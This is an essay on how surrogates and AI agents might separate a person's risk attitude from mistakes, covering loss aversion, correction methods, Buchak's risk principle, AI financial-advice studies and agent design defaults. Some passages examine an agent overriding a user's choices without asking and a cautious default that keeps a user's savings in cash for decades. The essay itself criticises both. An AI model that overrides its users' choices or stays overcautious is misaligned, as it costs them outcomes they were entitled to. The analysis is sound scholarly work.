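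Supporters of correcting think that many choices about risk resemble hers. People misjudge probabilities, as most of the Swiss adults did when they overestimated their chances of surviving CPR. They are swayed by how a choice is worded, and they give losses extra weight. They also judge each gamble alone instead of together with the others they face, a habit economists call *narrow framing*. If someone would disown a choice after seeing what produced it, an agent that repeats the choice doesn't seem to help them.

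Wording alone can have a large effect on how much people value something. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what price they would sell it. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with either a mug or cash, but the median valuation was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. The sellers presumably thought of the mug as something to lose.

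An agent that receives a $5 offer for a student's mug should accept it on the choosers' valuation of $3.12 and refuse it on the sellers' valuation of $7.12. Few people would think the wording is a good reason to double the price, so at least one valuation is mistaken. But the experiment doesn't show whether the sellers' is too high or the choosers' is too low.

### One hundred small bets

Owen, an imaginary investor, gives a loss 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain. That was the median figure in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1992 experiments, though later estimates average nearer 2. Someone offers him a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100. The average gain is $25, but he values the bet at:

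0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −37.5

He refuses, as anyone would who weighted losses more than 1.5 times as heavily as gains. Now suppose he can take several of these bets and judges them by the total he wins or loses.

| Bets taken together | Average gain | Chance of an overall loss | Value to Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | 50% | −37.5 |
| 2 | $50 | 25% | −12.5 |
| 3 | $75 | 50% | +4.7 |
| 100 | $2,500 | about 2% | about +2,487 |

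Three bets are enough to change his mind, because when he loses overall he usually loses only $50. With a hundred bets, he loses money only if he wins fewer than 40 tosses. His loss aversion is the same in every row, and only the number of bets he considers at once changes. An agent that copied his refusal a hundred times would earn him nothing, although by his own weights he would have wanted the whole series.

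In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson wrote about a colleague much like Owen. The colleague refused a single coin toss to win $200 or lose $100, but offered to take a hundred such tosses. Samuelson thought the mistake was accepting the hundred. If the colleague would refuse one toss however rich or poor he was, he would refuse the hundredth whatever had happened before it. The 99th toss would then be the last, so he would refuse that too, and so on back to the first.

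If Owen maximized expected utility and refused his bet at every level of wealth because extra money mattered less to him as he got richer, each additional $250 would have to cut the value of a further dollar by at least a third. Once he was $5,000 richer, another dollar would be worth less than a thirtieth of a cent to him. (Matthew Rabin published a general version of this result in 2000.) Nobody values money like that, so Owen more likely refuses because he starts counting gains and losses from zero at every toss.

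The case for taking all hundred bets also assumes that the bets are independent and that Owen can cover his losses. If they all depended on the same event, they would amount to one bet to win $15,000 or lose $10,000, and Owen would have good reason to refuse. If he had only $500, he would have a 1-in-32 chance of losing all of it in the first five tosses. The case also requires that a hundred bets be on offer, and a patient chooses between the two treatments only once.

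People seem to take more risk when they look at several bets together. In a 1997 experiment by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters, students could repeatedly stake money on a lottery with a one-in-three chance of paying 2.5 times the stake. Otherwise, they lost the stake. Those who decided and saw results one round at a time staked about half their money, while those who did so three rounds at a time staked about two-thirds. An agent could use this effect openly by asking Owen to set a policy for the year instead of approving each trade. Hiding his losses to keep him calm would not be open, unless he had asked for it.

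Someone who refuses a bet may not be loss-averse. Mei, another imaginary investor, uses the cautious risk function r(p) = p² from Buchak's theory. At worst she loses $100, and she has a 50% chance of doing $250 better than that. Her risk function gives that chance a weight of 0.5² = 0.25, so she values the bet at −100 + 0.25 × 250 = −37.5. This is the same value Owen gives it, though Mei gives losses no special weight.

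A choice between a certain $100 and a coin toss for $250 or nothing can separate Owen from Mei. As before, the toss leaves them $150 better off or $100 worse off than the safe choice. Owen now sees only gains, so he values the toss at $125 and takes it, while Mei values it at $62.50 and chooses the $100. Owen's caution disappeared when the wording changed but Mei's remained, which gives an agent more reason to respect hers. However, Mei, too, would want the hundred bets as a package, which she would value at roughly $1,800. An agent that refused each bet separately on her behalf would be copying narrow framing that her caution doesn't justify.

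### Removing distortions by calculation

An agent can put these questions to Owen and Mei, but a doctor can't put them to an unconscious patient. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed a way to correct a person's recorded choices when nobody can discuss them with the person. Suppose the patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, and her answers conflict with expected utility. The doctor would proceed as follows:

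1. Fit Tversky and Kahneman's *cumulative prospect theory* to her answers. This theory describes how people actually choose, using the utility of each outcome, the extra weight on losses, and a function that turns each stated probability into the weight she seems to give it.
2. Keep the utilities, but reset the weight on losses to 1 and replace the probability weights with the true probabilities.
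3. Choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

The method can reverse the patient's choice between the two treatments. Suppose her answers show that she values every year equally but treats a 10% chance of a loss as if it were 17%, about what Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply for a typical person. Under Treatment 1, she would lose 2 years for certain. Under Treatment 2, the chance of losing 18 years feels like a loss of 0.17 × 18 = 3.06 years, so she would choose Treatment 1. (Loss aversion makes no difference, because she sees both options as losses.) With the true probability, the expected loss under Treatment 2 is only 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years, so the doctor gives her Treatment 2.

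The doctor has helped her if the 17% was a mistake. But a patient who has Mei's risk function and understands the odds perfectly gives the bad outcome a weight of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Her survey answers would look much the same, and by correcting her the doctor would erase an attitude that Buchak considers rational. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether people are weighting risks or making errors about probability.

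Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, makes this objection without relying on Buchak. She accepts for the sake of argument that rational people maximize expected utility, and asks whether the method at least respects people's goals while improving how they pursue them. Her example is the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally. Given a choice between 47 cookies for certain and an even chance of 100 or none, he takes the 47. His cousin values cookies the same way but takes the gamble. Thoma finds neither irrational. Both can also satisfy the axioms of expected utility, if the Cookie Monster's utility function curves to reflect his caution as well as how much he values cookies.

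The correction would give him the gamble because it allows no caution beyond what comes from how much he values the results. Thoma compares this to sending someone down the right-hand road when they prefer the left and both lead equally well to where they are going. She reports a partial answer from Bleichrodt and colleagues, who meant to remove only the loss aversion that depends on irrelevant changes of wording and to keep any that a person has real reasons for. She replies that the two are hard to separate in practice. Two people can make identical choices even when one cares only about money and the other about the chance of avoiding any loss.

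Some evidence supports the method. Thoma cites studies in which the utilities researchers inferred using prospect theory matched people's direct judgments of how much they valued each outcome. If that held generally, step 2 would at least start from an accurate account of what people want. But the studies covered few kinds of gamble, and even accurate utilities would not show that people were trying to be risk-neutral.

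Thoma prefers a smaller correction. The doctor would look for the expected-utility model that fits the patient's own choices most closely, and so would change as few of them as possible. With a square-root utility for years of life, for instance, the patient would get Treatment 1, which she would have picked herself. So two doctors could start from the same survey, both follow expected utility, and choose different treatments.

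Her proposal to fit the patient's answers as closely as possible is safer when those answers mostly reflect the patient's attitude to risk, and worse when they mostly reflect how the questions were worded. If the patient stated one preference when the question mentioned deaths and another when it mentioned survivors, the closest fit would fall somewhere between the two, with no reason to think it was closer to her real preference. A doctor who knows that the wording pushed the patient towards caution should discount those answers. Neither method can replace evidence about why she answered as she did.

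### Whether an undistorted chooser exists

Infante and colleagues object to trying to recover what people would choose without their biases. They think doing so means picturing each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and correction as a way to discover what that agent wants. They see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

They illustrate this with Joe, who visits a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. If Joe had unlimited intelligence, information, memory and self-control, he would know everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but these facts might not settle which is better for him. He would still feel drawn to whatever was at the front, and would make no error of reasoning by taking it. So the real Joe may have no "true" preference for a cafeteria manager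 to serve.

Infante and colleagues apply the same reasoning to risk. Many people choose a guaranteed $500,000 over a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. The correction method treats this Allais-type pattern as if people had used the wrong probabilities. But the experimenter has just told them the probabilities, and they could presumably repeat them correctly if asked.

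The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found expected utility theory, made these choices himself and then changed one of them. He pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. In each pair, 89 tickets paid the same whichever gamble he chose, so only the other 11 mattered. On those 11 tickets, both pairs offered the same choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain sum, so he switched to the smaller but likelier prize in the second pair and said he had corrected an error.

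Savage's change of mind is good evidence that a person can disown a risky choice after seeing it differently, but it doesn't show that everyone should make the same correction. Someone else could look at the same tickets, keep the long shot and give up the certain $500,000 instead. A third person could reject Savage's view that the 89 shared tickets are irrelevant. An agent could show a user the tickets, but it could not tell from the user's original two choices which of these responses the user would have.

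Some corrections don't require assuming that a person has an inner agent. Infante and colleagues accept that a household that pays more than it needs to for the same electricity has made a mistake. They would also let a doctor adjust a patient's conflicting answers to fit a workable model, as long as the doctor didn't claim to have found what the patient really wanted. The treatment might be the same, but the doctor would have to defend it as a reasonable choice rather than as the patient's own preference.

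*The Econ within or the Econ above* also replies to Infante and colleagues, arguing that rationality can concern how a person's preferences fit together, whatever reasoning produced them. Corrected preferences then have to meet a standard of coherence, but no hidden chooser needs to have formed them. This answers the psychological objection but not the practical one, because Savage's two choices could be made coherent in more than one way.

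Harrison and Ross (2017), in *Varieties of paternalism and the heterogeneity of utility structures*, avoid the inner agent by treating preferences as patterns in behaviour, not as states hidden in the mind. Suppose a woman buys an expensive insurance policy. Treating the purchase itself as proof that she is better off would rule out any mistake, so Harrison and Ross would compare it with a series of her other choices, such as choices between lotteries in a laboratory. If those showed her to be only slightly risk-averse, the policy probably cost more than the protection was worth to her.

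This bases correction on the person's own standard, but it assumes, as Harrison and Ross acknowledge, that her attitude to risk is fairly stable across settings. Holt and Laury's review of risk tests and the survey by Dohmen and colleagues both give reasons to doubt that, so a pattern in her other insurance choices would be better evidence.

Harrison and Ross, drawing on consulting work for a South African seller of investment products, considered two ways to influence customers. *Nudging* changes the setting of a choice, for example by enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out, while *boosting* teaches people to choose better, for example by presenting a 10% risk as 10 people in 100. Boosting looks more respectful because people can ignore what they learn, but Harrison and Ross found the distinction hard to apply to their own project and concluded that each such case needs its own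 ethical judgment. An AI agent raises the same difficulty when it explains a risk and recommends a fund in one message. If Owen then buys the fund, he may have understood the explanation or only followed the recommendation.

### What human advisers do with other people's money

Human financial advisers may not be good at telling a client's risk attitude from a mistake. Stephen Foerster, Juhani Linnainmaa and colleagues studied Canadian advisers and their clients in *Retail Financial Advice* (2017). They found that advisers tended to put clients into similar portfolios whatever the clients' risk tolerance or age. An adviser's own portfolio was a good predictor of a client's, even after the researchers accounted for the client's characteristics. The advisers led clients to take more risk, which raised the clients' expected returns, but fees averaged more than 2.7% a year, enough to cancel that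 gain.

Financial advisers give bad advice partly because they believe in it, and not only because of bad incentives. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero found that advisers typically invested their own money as they told clients to. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well and preferred expensive funds to cheap index funds. They kept expensive portfolios even after leaving the industry. These advisers were sincerely passing on their own mistakes, rather than copying their clients or correcting them by any defensible standard.

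### Lifetimes of AI advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, tested what would happen to people who took financial advice from AI models all their lives. They had about 1,000 American adults write prompts that described their finances and asked for advice on spending and investing. They also simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. For each simulated year, they took a prompt by someone of similar age, income and employment, inserted the simulated person's figures, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest, and the simulation applied random changes in pay, employment and markets before the next year.

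They compared the results with *life-cycle theory*, economists' account of how people should save and invest to keep their living standards steady. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had under $10,000 in savings. If the simulated people followed the advice, over 99% of them would own shares at some point, nearly all in diversified funds, and they would hold fewer shares after age 45. Nearly everyone would have a sizeable reserve by age 30. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced similar results.

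The advice was cruder in its details. GPT-5.2 favoured round numbers, such as saving 10% or 20% of income. Simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending by about half even when they had savings, whereas in the theoretical model spending hardly fell. Spending became steadier when the researchers replaced the ordinary prompts with a detailed one that mentioned life-cycle planning and stated all the relevant facts.

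Moving closer to the theory helps people only where the theory applies to them. Under the standard theory, even a very cautious person should own a few shares, as long as shares pay more on average than bonds and don't fall whenever her wages do. Getting her to own some therefore corrects a mistake under most attitudes to risk, at least if expected utility is the right standard. How many she should own depends on her attitude to risk. The simulated people held about 65% of their savings in shares on average. Choukhmane and colleagues calculated that GPT-5.2's advice would suit someone with a risk aversion of 5.2, on a scale where 0 is neutral. That person would also have to give next year's well-being about 4% more weight than this year's. They suggest that this unusual patience could be a form of paternalism, which pushes people to save more than they would choose to.

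Advice also varied with who had written the prompt. With only women's prompts, the simulated people held 3.5 percentage points less in risky assets than with men's, and had about $60,000 less at age 60. Prompts from people with low financial literacy led to 2.4 points less in risky assets and about $46,000 less wealth. Prompts from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to recommendations to save less, and so to about $100,000 less wealth.

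Some of these differences may be legitimate. A woman who mentions her debts has given the model a reason to be careful. But a person who asks only about savings accounts may not know that index funds exist, and a model that answers only her question won't tell her about them. So the people most likely to benefit from correction may get less of it.

To measure how much the model responded to gender itself, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that didn't mention gender. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" lowered the recommended share of risky assets by about half a percentage point, a third of the total gap between men and women in this test. Choukhmane told Vereckey in an interview for *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that some differences are reasonable because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk. He would like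 models to tell users when they make such inferences. An adviser who assumed that a woman was cautious would be copying a stereotype, since the popular Holt and Laury risk test rarely shows a difference between the sexes.

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Biased echoes*. In four studies, AI models' investment advice increased portfolio risk by concentrating money in particular countries and industries, chasing trends, favouring active investing and raising costs. Attempts to remove these biases only partly worked. The models may have improved since then, but the two sets of results are also compatible, because Choukhmane and colleagues put all diversified share funds into one category. A fund full of American technology companies could count as diversified in their simulation but as concentrated by both country and industry in Winder and colleagues'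 measures.

Putting all of one's money into one industry is more clearly a mistake than being cautious. It usually adds risk without raising the average return, and even a risk-neutral investor has no reason to want that. An agent could therefore advise against it without first settling how much risk the user should take. The same holds for paying high fees on a fund that performs no better than a cheap one.

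### What people impose when they restrict others

If correction needs judgment, the motives of the people judging matter. Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels studied these motives in *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021). In their experiment, some participants decided which payment options others could choose from. They often removed options that paid sooner but less in total, even though they could have offered advice instead, and they believed that removing them helped the people they restricted.

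Participants removed the impatient options even when every payment lay in the future, although such limits are usually defended on the grounds that immediate money tempts people to act against their own plans. They acted as if they wanted other people to live up to the ideals they held for themselves, and did not mainly remove options that they wished they could resist. Those who intervened in the laboratory were also more likely to support real paternalistic policies.

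The experiment was about patience, and people may behave differently when they restrict risk. But it still gives us a reason to doubt the belief that we are correcting a mistake, even when that belief is sincere. Someone who admires prudence may see every long shot as a mistake, and someone who made money in shares may think the same of every savings account. The Canadian advisers seem to have had the same trouble setting aside their own views.

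### How to tell whether a correction helped

A better result does not prove that a correction was right. If an agent takes Owen's single bet against his wishes, it has a 50% chance of winning him $150, but a win would not be evidence that he was wrong to refuse. A shift in people's choices towards a theory does not prove that a correction was right either, unless they share the aims that the theory assumes.

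Better evidence comes from showing people the suspected mistake and letting them choose again.

| Suspected mistake | What to show the person | Evidence of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged odds | The true odds | The person changes the choice |
| Framing | The same options described as gains and as losses | The answers differ, and the person settles on one |
| Narrow framing | The likely total from the whole series of gambles | The person accepts the series but had refused each gamble |

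The explanation can itself sway people's choices, so researchers should vary who gives it and which option it favours, and ask people again some weeks later. If people endorse whatever they heard last, their new choice deserves no more trust than the old one. Anyone who understands the odds, sees the whole series and still refuses is showing their attitude to risk, so the agent has no mistake to correct.

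To test an agent that corrects users' choices without asking, a developer could randomly assign users to one of three versions. The first would copy their past choices, the second would explain suspected mistakes and let them decide, and the third would correct those mistakes automatically. Some months later, all the users would see what each version would have done for them and say which they wanted to keep. Their answers should not depend on which version happened to make the most money that year. The developer should also check whether the corrected users' portfolios still differed. If the third version moved both cautious and bold users to the same portfolio, it probably removed their risk attitudes along with their mistakes.

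Researchers can't run that trial on unconscious patients, but they could test the methods on people who can still answer. They would survey a group of patients, then interview each one about inconsistencies in their answers until the patient was satisfied with the result. They would then use Bleichrodt and colleagues' correction and Thoma's closest fit to predict, from the survey answers alone, what the patients said after the interview. If many patients remained cautious after understanding the odds, the first method would fail to predict their caution, but the second might not.

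## Which risk attitude to use when the person's own is unknown

Every method for telling a risk attitude from a mistake needs evidence about the person, such as survey answers, past trades or a conversation. An AI agent has almost none for a new user, and a doctor may have none for an unconscious stranger, but both still have to decide how much risk to take. The doctor is usually legally required to act in the patient's best interests, but that standard doesn't specify which risk attitude to use.

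### Buchak's risk principle

Buchak has proposed the *risk principle* for these cases. Under this principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's risk attitude if it is known. Otherwise, they should choose as though the person had the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

In one of Buchak's examples, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. Heat would greatly help a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you should apply ice, even if you would try heat on yourself, unless a pulled muscle were very unlikely. If you were buying him ice cream and didn't know his favourite flavour, she thinks you could choose the one most people prefer. But she thinks you shouldn't take a risk for him just because most people would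 take it, if a sizeable minority would refuse.

The phrase "within reason" limits how cautious you should be. As Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains, Buchak distinguishes rational attitudes, which only have to be coherent, from reasonable ones, which also have to be sensible. She suggests that a person can reasonably care about the worse half of the possible results about five times as much as the better half, but not much more than that. In her formula, a 50% chance of an improvement then has a weight of 1/6. A coin toss that wins *G* or loses *L* is worth taking at that limit only if:

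−L + (1/6) × (G + L) > 0, which is the same as G > 5L

The possible gain must therefore be more than five times the possible loss. Owen, who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, would accept a much smaller gain.

A doctor who followed the principle would give an unconscious stranger Treatment 1, the certain loss of two years. If the weights follow r(p) = p^2.585, which equals 1/6 when p is 0.5, the 90% chance of losing no years under Treatment 2 has a weight of 0.76. Treatment 2 is then worth 2 + 0.76 × 18 = 15.7 years, against 18 for Treatment 1. The doctor could choose Treatment 2 only if the chance of the bad result fell below about 4.5%, compared with about 11% for a risk-neutral patient.

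### Whether anyone can fault you for being too careful

Buchak defends the principle by appealing to what the other person could complain about. In an example that Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss, she drives a carpool and finds that the back seatbelts don't work. She would need everyone's permission to drive with the belts broken, but she could fix them and arrive late without permission, even if all the passengers would rather have taken the risk.

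The example is persuasive partly because the delay does so little harm. If one passenger would miss a job interview, the driver should at least phone before starting the repair. The example also has an obvious safe starting point, because the passengers are at home until the driver collects them. Someone who hands her savings to an agent has no such starting point, since leaving the money in cash is as much the agent's decision as buying shares.

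Grace, an imaginary user, gives an agent $100,000 to invest for her retirement in 20 years and doesn't mention risk. In this example, cash keeps its value after inflation, while shares have an even chance each year of gaining 25% or losing 10%. In the first year, shares could gain her $25,000 or lose her $10,000. The gain is only 2.5 times the loss, so an agent that counts every dollar equally and uses Buchak's limit keeps the money in cash. It reasons the same way every year, and Grace retires with $100,000. If it had bought shares and kept them, she would most likely have had about $325,000, with a 6% chance of ending up with less than she started with.

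Grace has good reason to complain. Clatterbuck and colleagues make the same point about a financial planner who is more cautious than a client. Money the client could have gained has the same kind of value as money the client already has, so they see no reason to treat a missed gain as much less serious than a loss. They also argue that treating it as less serious already assumes a strong kind of risk aversion. The claim that nobody can fault a careful choice therefore can't independently support caution.

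Narrow framing is part of the problem in Grace's case. If the agent applies the same very cautious attitude, with the curve from the two treatments, to all 20 years at once, keeping the money in shares is worth about $221,000 to her, more than twice as much as cash. An agent with a cautious default should therefore apply it to the whole plan.

Buchak has offered another defence, which Thoma reports in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*. The defence treats a gamble as dividing benefits among a person's possible future selves, and gives priority to those who would be worst off. The Grace who retires after a market crash would then matter more than the Grace who retires rich. Thoma objects that we would need a further reason to drop this priority once we know the person's attitude. If the unlucky Grace has a special claim on the agent, it isn't clear why she should lose it because the present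 Grace likes risk.

The principle also has surprising results when people extend it to future generations. Buchak uses it to support very cautious climate policy, since nobody knows the risk attitudes of people not yet born. But the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that the same caution could lead someone who wants to maximize total welfare to prefer voluntary human extinction, because a surviving humanity might have a terrible future. Mogensen replies that respecting people's risk attitudes means asking how good a gamble is for each of them, which makes no sense for someone who would exist in only some of the outcomes. His objection doesn't apply to patients and users, who already exist.

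### Choosing for people with only bad options

The case for taking risks is strongest when the safe option is also bad. In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht argues that someone choosing for another person may sometimes take a risk that lowers that person's expected utility. She wants a justification the person could accept however the gamble turned out, and thinks this is easier to find when all the options are bad. As Thoma describes the argument, the gamble must offer a chance of reaching the minimally decent life to which everyone is entitled.

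Suppose an aid agency has to choose seed for a farming family it cannot reach before planting. The family needs $1,000 a year for a decent life. A familiar crop will reliably earn $600. A new one has a 20% chance of earning $1,200 and an 80% chance of earning $400, for an average of $560. A risk-neutral or cautious agency would choose the familiar crop. Under Hecht's argument, the agency may be allowed to choose the new crop, because the familiar one guarantees that the family will stay poor.

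Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, thinks vulnerability usually calls for caution. Research on poverty suggests a single bad year can have lasting effects on people already close to destitution. If the family earned $400, for example, it might have to sell its animals and then be unable to recover. Jonker therefore proposes a *Vulnerability Veto*, which, between otherwise equal options, rejects the one that puts more risk on vulnerable people.

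The veto is weaker than Buchak's principle. It rules out the new crop here, because the familiar one has both a higher average and a higher minimum. But if the new crop's chance of success were 30%, its average would be $640, and Jonker would allow the agency to choose it for that reason. Similarly, Buchak's principle rules out Treatment 2, but the veto doesn't, because that treatment gives the patient more years on average.

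Whether Hecht or Jonker is right depends largely on what happens if the gamble fails. If the family would be about as badly off on $400 as on $600, it has little to lose, and Hecht's argument is convincing. But if the family would lose its land after a failed harvest, the gamble also risks every later chance of a decent life, and Jonker has the better case.

Jonker would rather not choose for the family. He gives priority to letting the people who bear a risk take part in the decision, and they may then be as bold as they like. He uses the veto only where this is impossible or unreliable. People may misstate their attitude to risk when they need something from the person asking. A worker competing for a factory job may claim not to mind dangerous machinery. An AI agent working for the user has less reason to expect such answers than one working for an employer or insurer.

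### Being more careful than the person would be

Buchak would replace caution with the person's own attitude once it is clear. Bovens, in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, makes the stronger claim that someone choosing for another person may be more careful even when that attitude is known. His main example is Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi's finding that doctors performed unplanned caesarean sections less often on mothers who were doctors than on other mothers.

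Bovens suggests that obstetricians carry out a fellow doctor's decision when she is the patient, but feel that they are making the decision for other patients. With those patients, an obstetrician may refuse to risk a death "on my watch", although he would take the same risk himself. Bovens assumes that the other mothers would be as willing as the doctors to take the risk if fully informed.

He models the choice on a scale where 0 is the death of the mother or baby and 1 is a successful vaginal birth. Suppose that a vaginal birth has a two-thirds chance of success and a one-third chance of death, and that a caesarean is certain to produce a result worth 0.66, because recovery takes longer. (These odds are only for illustration.) The mother slightly prefers a vaginal birth, which averages 0.67. The obstetrician, however, adds caution of his own by averaging the square roots of the values and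 then squaring the result:

(2/3 × √1 + 1/3 × √0)² = 0.44

He therefore prefers the caesarean, and she has the longer recovery.

The study gives this explanation only weak support. Caesareans pay better than vaginal births, and Bovens acknowledges that the difference between doctors and other mothers disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary. He also notes that Buchak's principle could explain the pattern, since an obstetrician is likely to know more about another doctor's attitude to risk. Even if obstetricians feel as he describes, that wouldn't show that they are entitled to overrule a mother who has told them what she wants.

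Bovens's view is more plausible when the person has no risk attitude yet. He discusses parents who must choose between town and country before they know whether their child will be disabled. The chance is 50%. In the country, the child's life would be worth 0 with the disability and 1 without it. In town, it would be worth 0.1 with the disability and 0.8 without it. The country has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.45, and Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve think parents of one child should choose it. Bovens would allow the parents to choose the town, which scores 0.37 on his square-root formula against 0.25 for the country.

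He points out that a disabled child in the country could complain that the parents gave too little weight to this possibility. But a healthy child in town could also complain of losing 0.2 so that a disabled child would have gained 0.1. Neither child can appeal to what they would have chosen. The parents have to decide which complaint matters more, and reasonable parents could choose either place.

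### What people do when they choose for others

Polman and Wu's meta-analysis found that people do not consistently choose cautiously for others. If they did, that would be some evidence that they accept a rule like Buchak's. Thoma infers that if people have a duty to copy the other person's attitude, or to use one fixed attitude, they regularly fail in it. Only the permissive view avoids this awkward conclusion.

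Whether people are cautious or bold when choosing for others may depend partly on what their community values. Earlier research found that people make riskier choices for others than for themselves in situations where risk-taking is valued. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) found the reverse for physical safety, where people value caution. So someone might encourage a shy friend to ask for a date and tell the same friend to move away from a sick passenger on a plane, but do neither herself. Guilt may also make people more cautious for others, since they seem to feel worse about causing someone a bad result than they feel good about causing a good one.

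Since Polman and Wu found little link between predicting others' choices and choosing for them, better predictions alone may not bring surrogates' decisions closer to what patients would choose. For the same reason, a developer who trains an agent on the choices people make for others could be teaching it what the choosers admire or fear being blamed for, rather than what the others wanted.

### Four defaults for an AI agent

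If a developer sets no default, users get whatever risk attitude the underlying model happens to have, which varies between models. The main alternatives are being cautious, being risk-neutral, using the population's average attitude, or asking first. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare the choice to buying tuberculosis tests. One test misses 10% of infections and gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people, while another misses 1% of infections and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Which test is better depends on whether a missed infection is worse than unnecessary treatment.

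Suppose an agent invests for ten users. Three would ideally keep 20% of their savings in shares, five 40%, and two, who are risk-neutral, 100%, so the average ideal is 46%. Let each user's loss be the square of the difference between their ideal percentage and the actual one, as in He and colleagues' model.

| Default | Loss to each user who wants 20% | Loss to each who wants 40% | Loss to each who wants 100% | Total for all ten |
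|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 20% in shares | 0 | 400 | 6,400 | 14,800 |
| Average: 46% in shares | 676 | 36 | 2,916 | 8,040 |
| Risk-neutral: 100% in shares | 6,400 | 3,600 | 0 | 37,200 |

The cautious default never exposes anyone to more risk than they want, but the two boldest users bear most of its cost. They may not notice, because the money they didn't make never appears on a statement. Users are much more likely to complain about a crash, and courts are more willing to compensate people for losses than for missed gains. A developer can therefore have a selfish reason to prefer this default. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that the developer's own attitude to risk influences the choice, since a cautious developer will worry more about causing losses than about withholding gains.

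Risk neutrality does worst in this example because most of the users are cautious, as most people are. It works better for small choices that an agent makes hundreds of times, because good and bad luck tend to even out. With retirement savings, risk neutrality exposes the most cautious people to the large losses they wanted to avoid.

The average has the lowest total, but it suits nobody exactly and gives the three most cautious users more than twice the risk they want. If too much risk were five times as bad as too little, the cautious default would have the lower total. Thoma describes a proposal by Tobey Scharding to judge public risks by the population's average attitude. That makes more sense for a dam, which exposes a whole town to the same danger, than for savings, which an agent can invest differently for each user.

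Asking first would do better than the average in this example if the burden on each user were less than 804 on the same scale and users answered accurately. Everyone would bear a small burden, instead of unusual users bearing a large loss. But people are bolder in answering hypothetical questions than in making real choices, and some will accept whatever the agent suggests. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose asking again after a bad result, when the agent could tell the user how likely that result had been and ask whether to keep taking such risks. The user's answer would then concern a real loss, though she might be more cautious that day than a month later. An agent could reduce that problem by asking after good results too.

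An agent that asks first still needs a default until the user replies. A cautious default is usually sensible for a short wait if it is easy to reverse. Keeping Grace's $100,000 in cash for a week would cost her about $140 on average. If she overlooked the question and the agent never repeated it, staying in cash would probably leave her about $225,000 poorer when she retired.

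## Who decides: the user, the developer or the law

If Grace's agent asks her about risk once and then leaves her savings in cash for 20 years, someone at the company that built it has made a large decision about her retirement by choosing the agent's risk attitude. A second power is to limit the attitudes on offer, for example by refusing to build an agent that would stake a user's savings on lottery tickets. A third is to override a particular choice, such as a single trade, whatever attitude the agent normally uses. These powers can belong to different people, as they usually do in medicine.

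### How medicine divides the powers

A patient with capacity chooses her own attitude to risk. If she must choose between certainly losing two years of life and a 10% chance of losing eighteen, she can take either without giving a reason. Her doctor limits her options by deciding which treatments to offer. As Clatterbuck and colleagues point out, he doesn't have to order every possible test for a very cautious patient or perform a dangerous operation for a bold one. She can refuse anything he offers, and he may not override her.

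If she loses capacity, her surrogate usually takes over the choice, but with less freedom than she had. Surrogates in Singapore have even less, according to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026). Doctors there who are deciding about resuscitation must consider the patient's best interests, but they do not have to follow her advance care plan or even the proxy she legally appointed. Her plan and her proxy can therefore inform the decision about which risk to take, but they can't settle it.

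Judges can override the others, but they do so one case at a time, after hearing from both sides, and they give reasons that a higher court can review. In the case of David James, higher courts did so twice. A developer who programs an agent to block certain trades overrides thousands of users in advance, without hearing from them. The same developer may also have chosen the agent's default risk attitude and decided which settings users can change, and medicine seldom gives one person that much control.

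### Seven ways to build an agent

Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven designs, in order of increasing control by the developer. To compare them, suppose that Grace's agent put her $100,000 into shares and a crash has left her with $60,000. Neither she nor the developer caused the crash, but someone is responsible for exposing her savings to it. Clatterbuck and colleagues tie responsibility to what each party understood and could control, but they do not assign blame for each design. The last column gives the answers their view suggests.

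| Design | Who sets the risk attitude | Who should answer for Grace's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | Grace, as the agent predicts what she would do | Grace if the agent read her correctly, the developer if it didn't |
| Deference with guardrails | Grace, within limits | The same, but also the developer if the limits were too loose |
| Partly adjustable default | The developer, with small adjustments to suit Grace | Mostly the developer |
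| Demographic profile | The developer, using data on people like Grace | The developer |
| Menu of fixed agents | Grace, by picking one | Grace if the descriptions were clear and accurate, otherwise the developer |
| Fixed attitude for each kind of task | The developer | The developer |
| One fixed attitude for everything | The developer | The developer, though Grace chose to use the agent |

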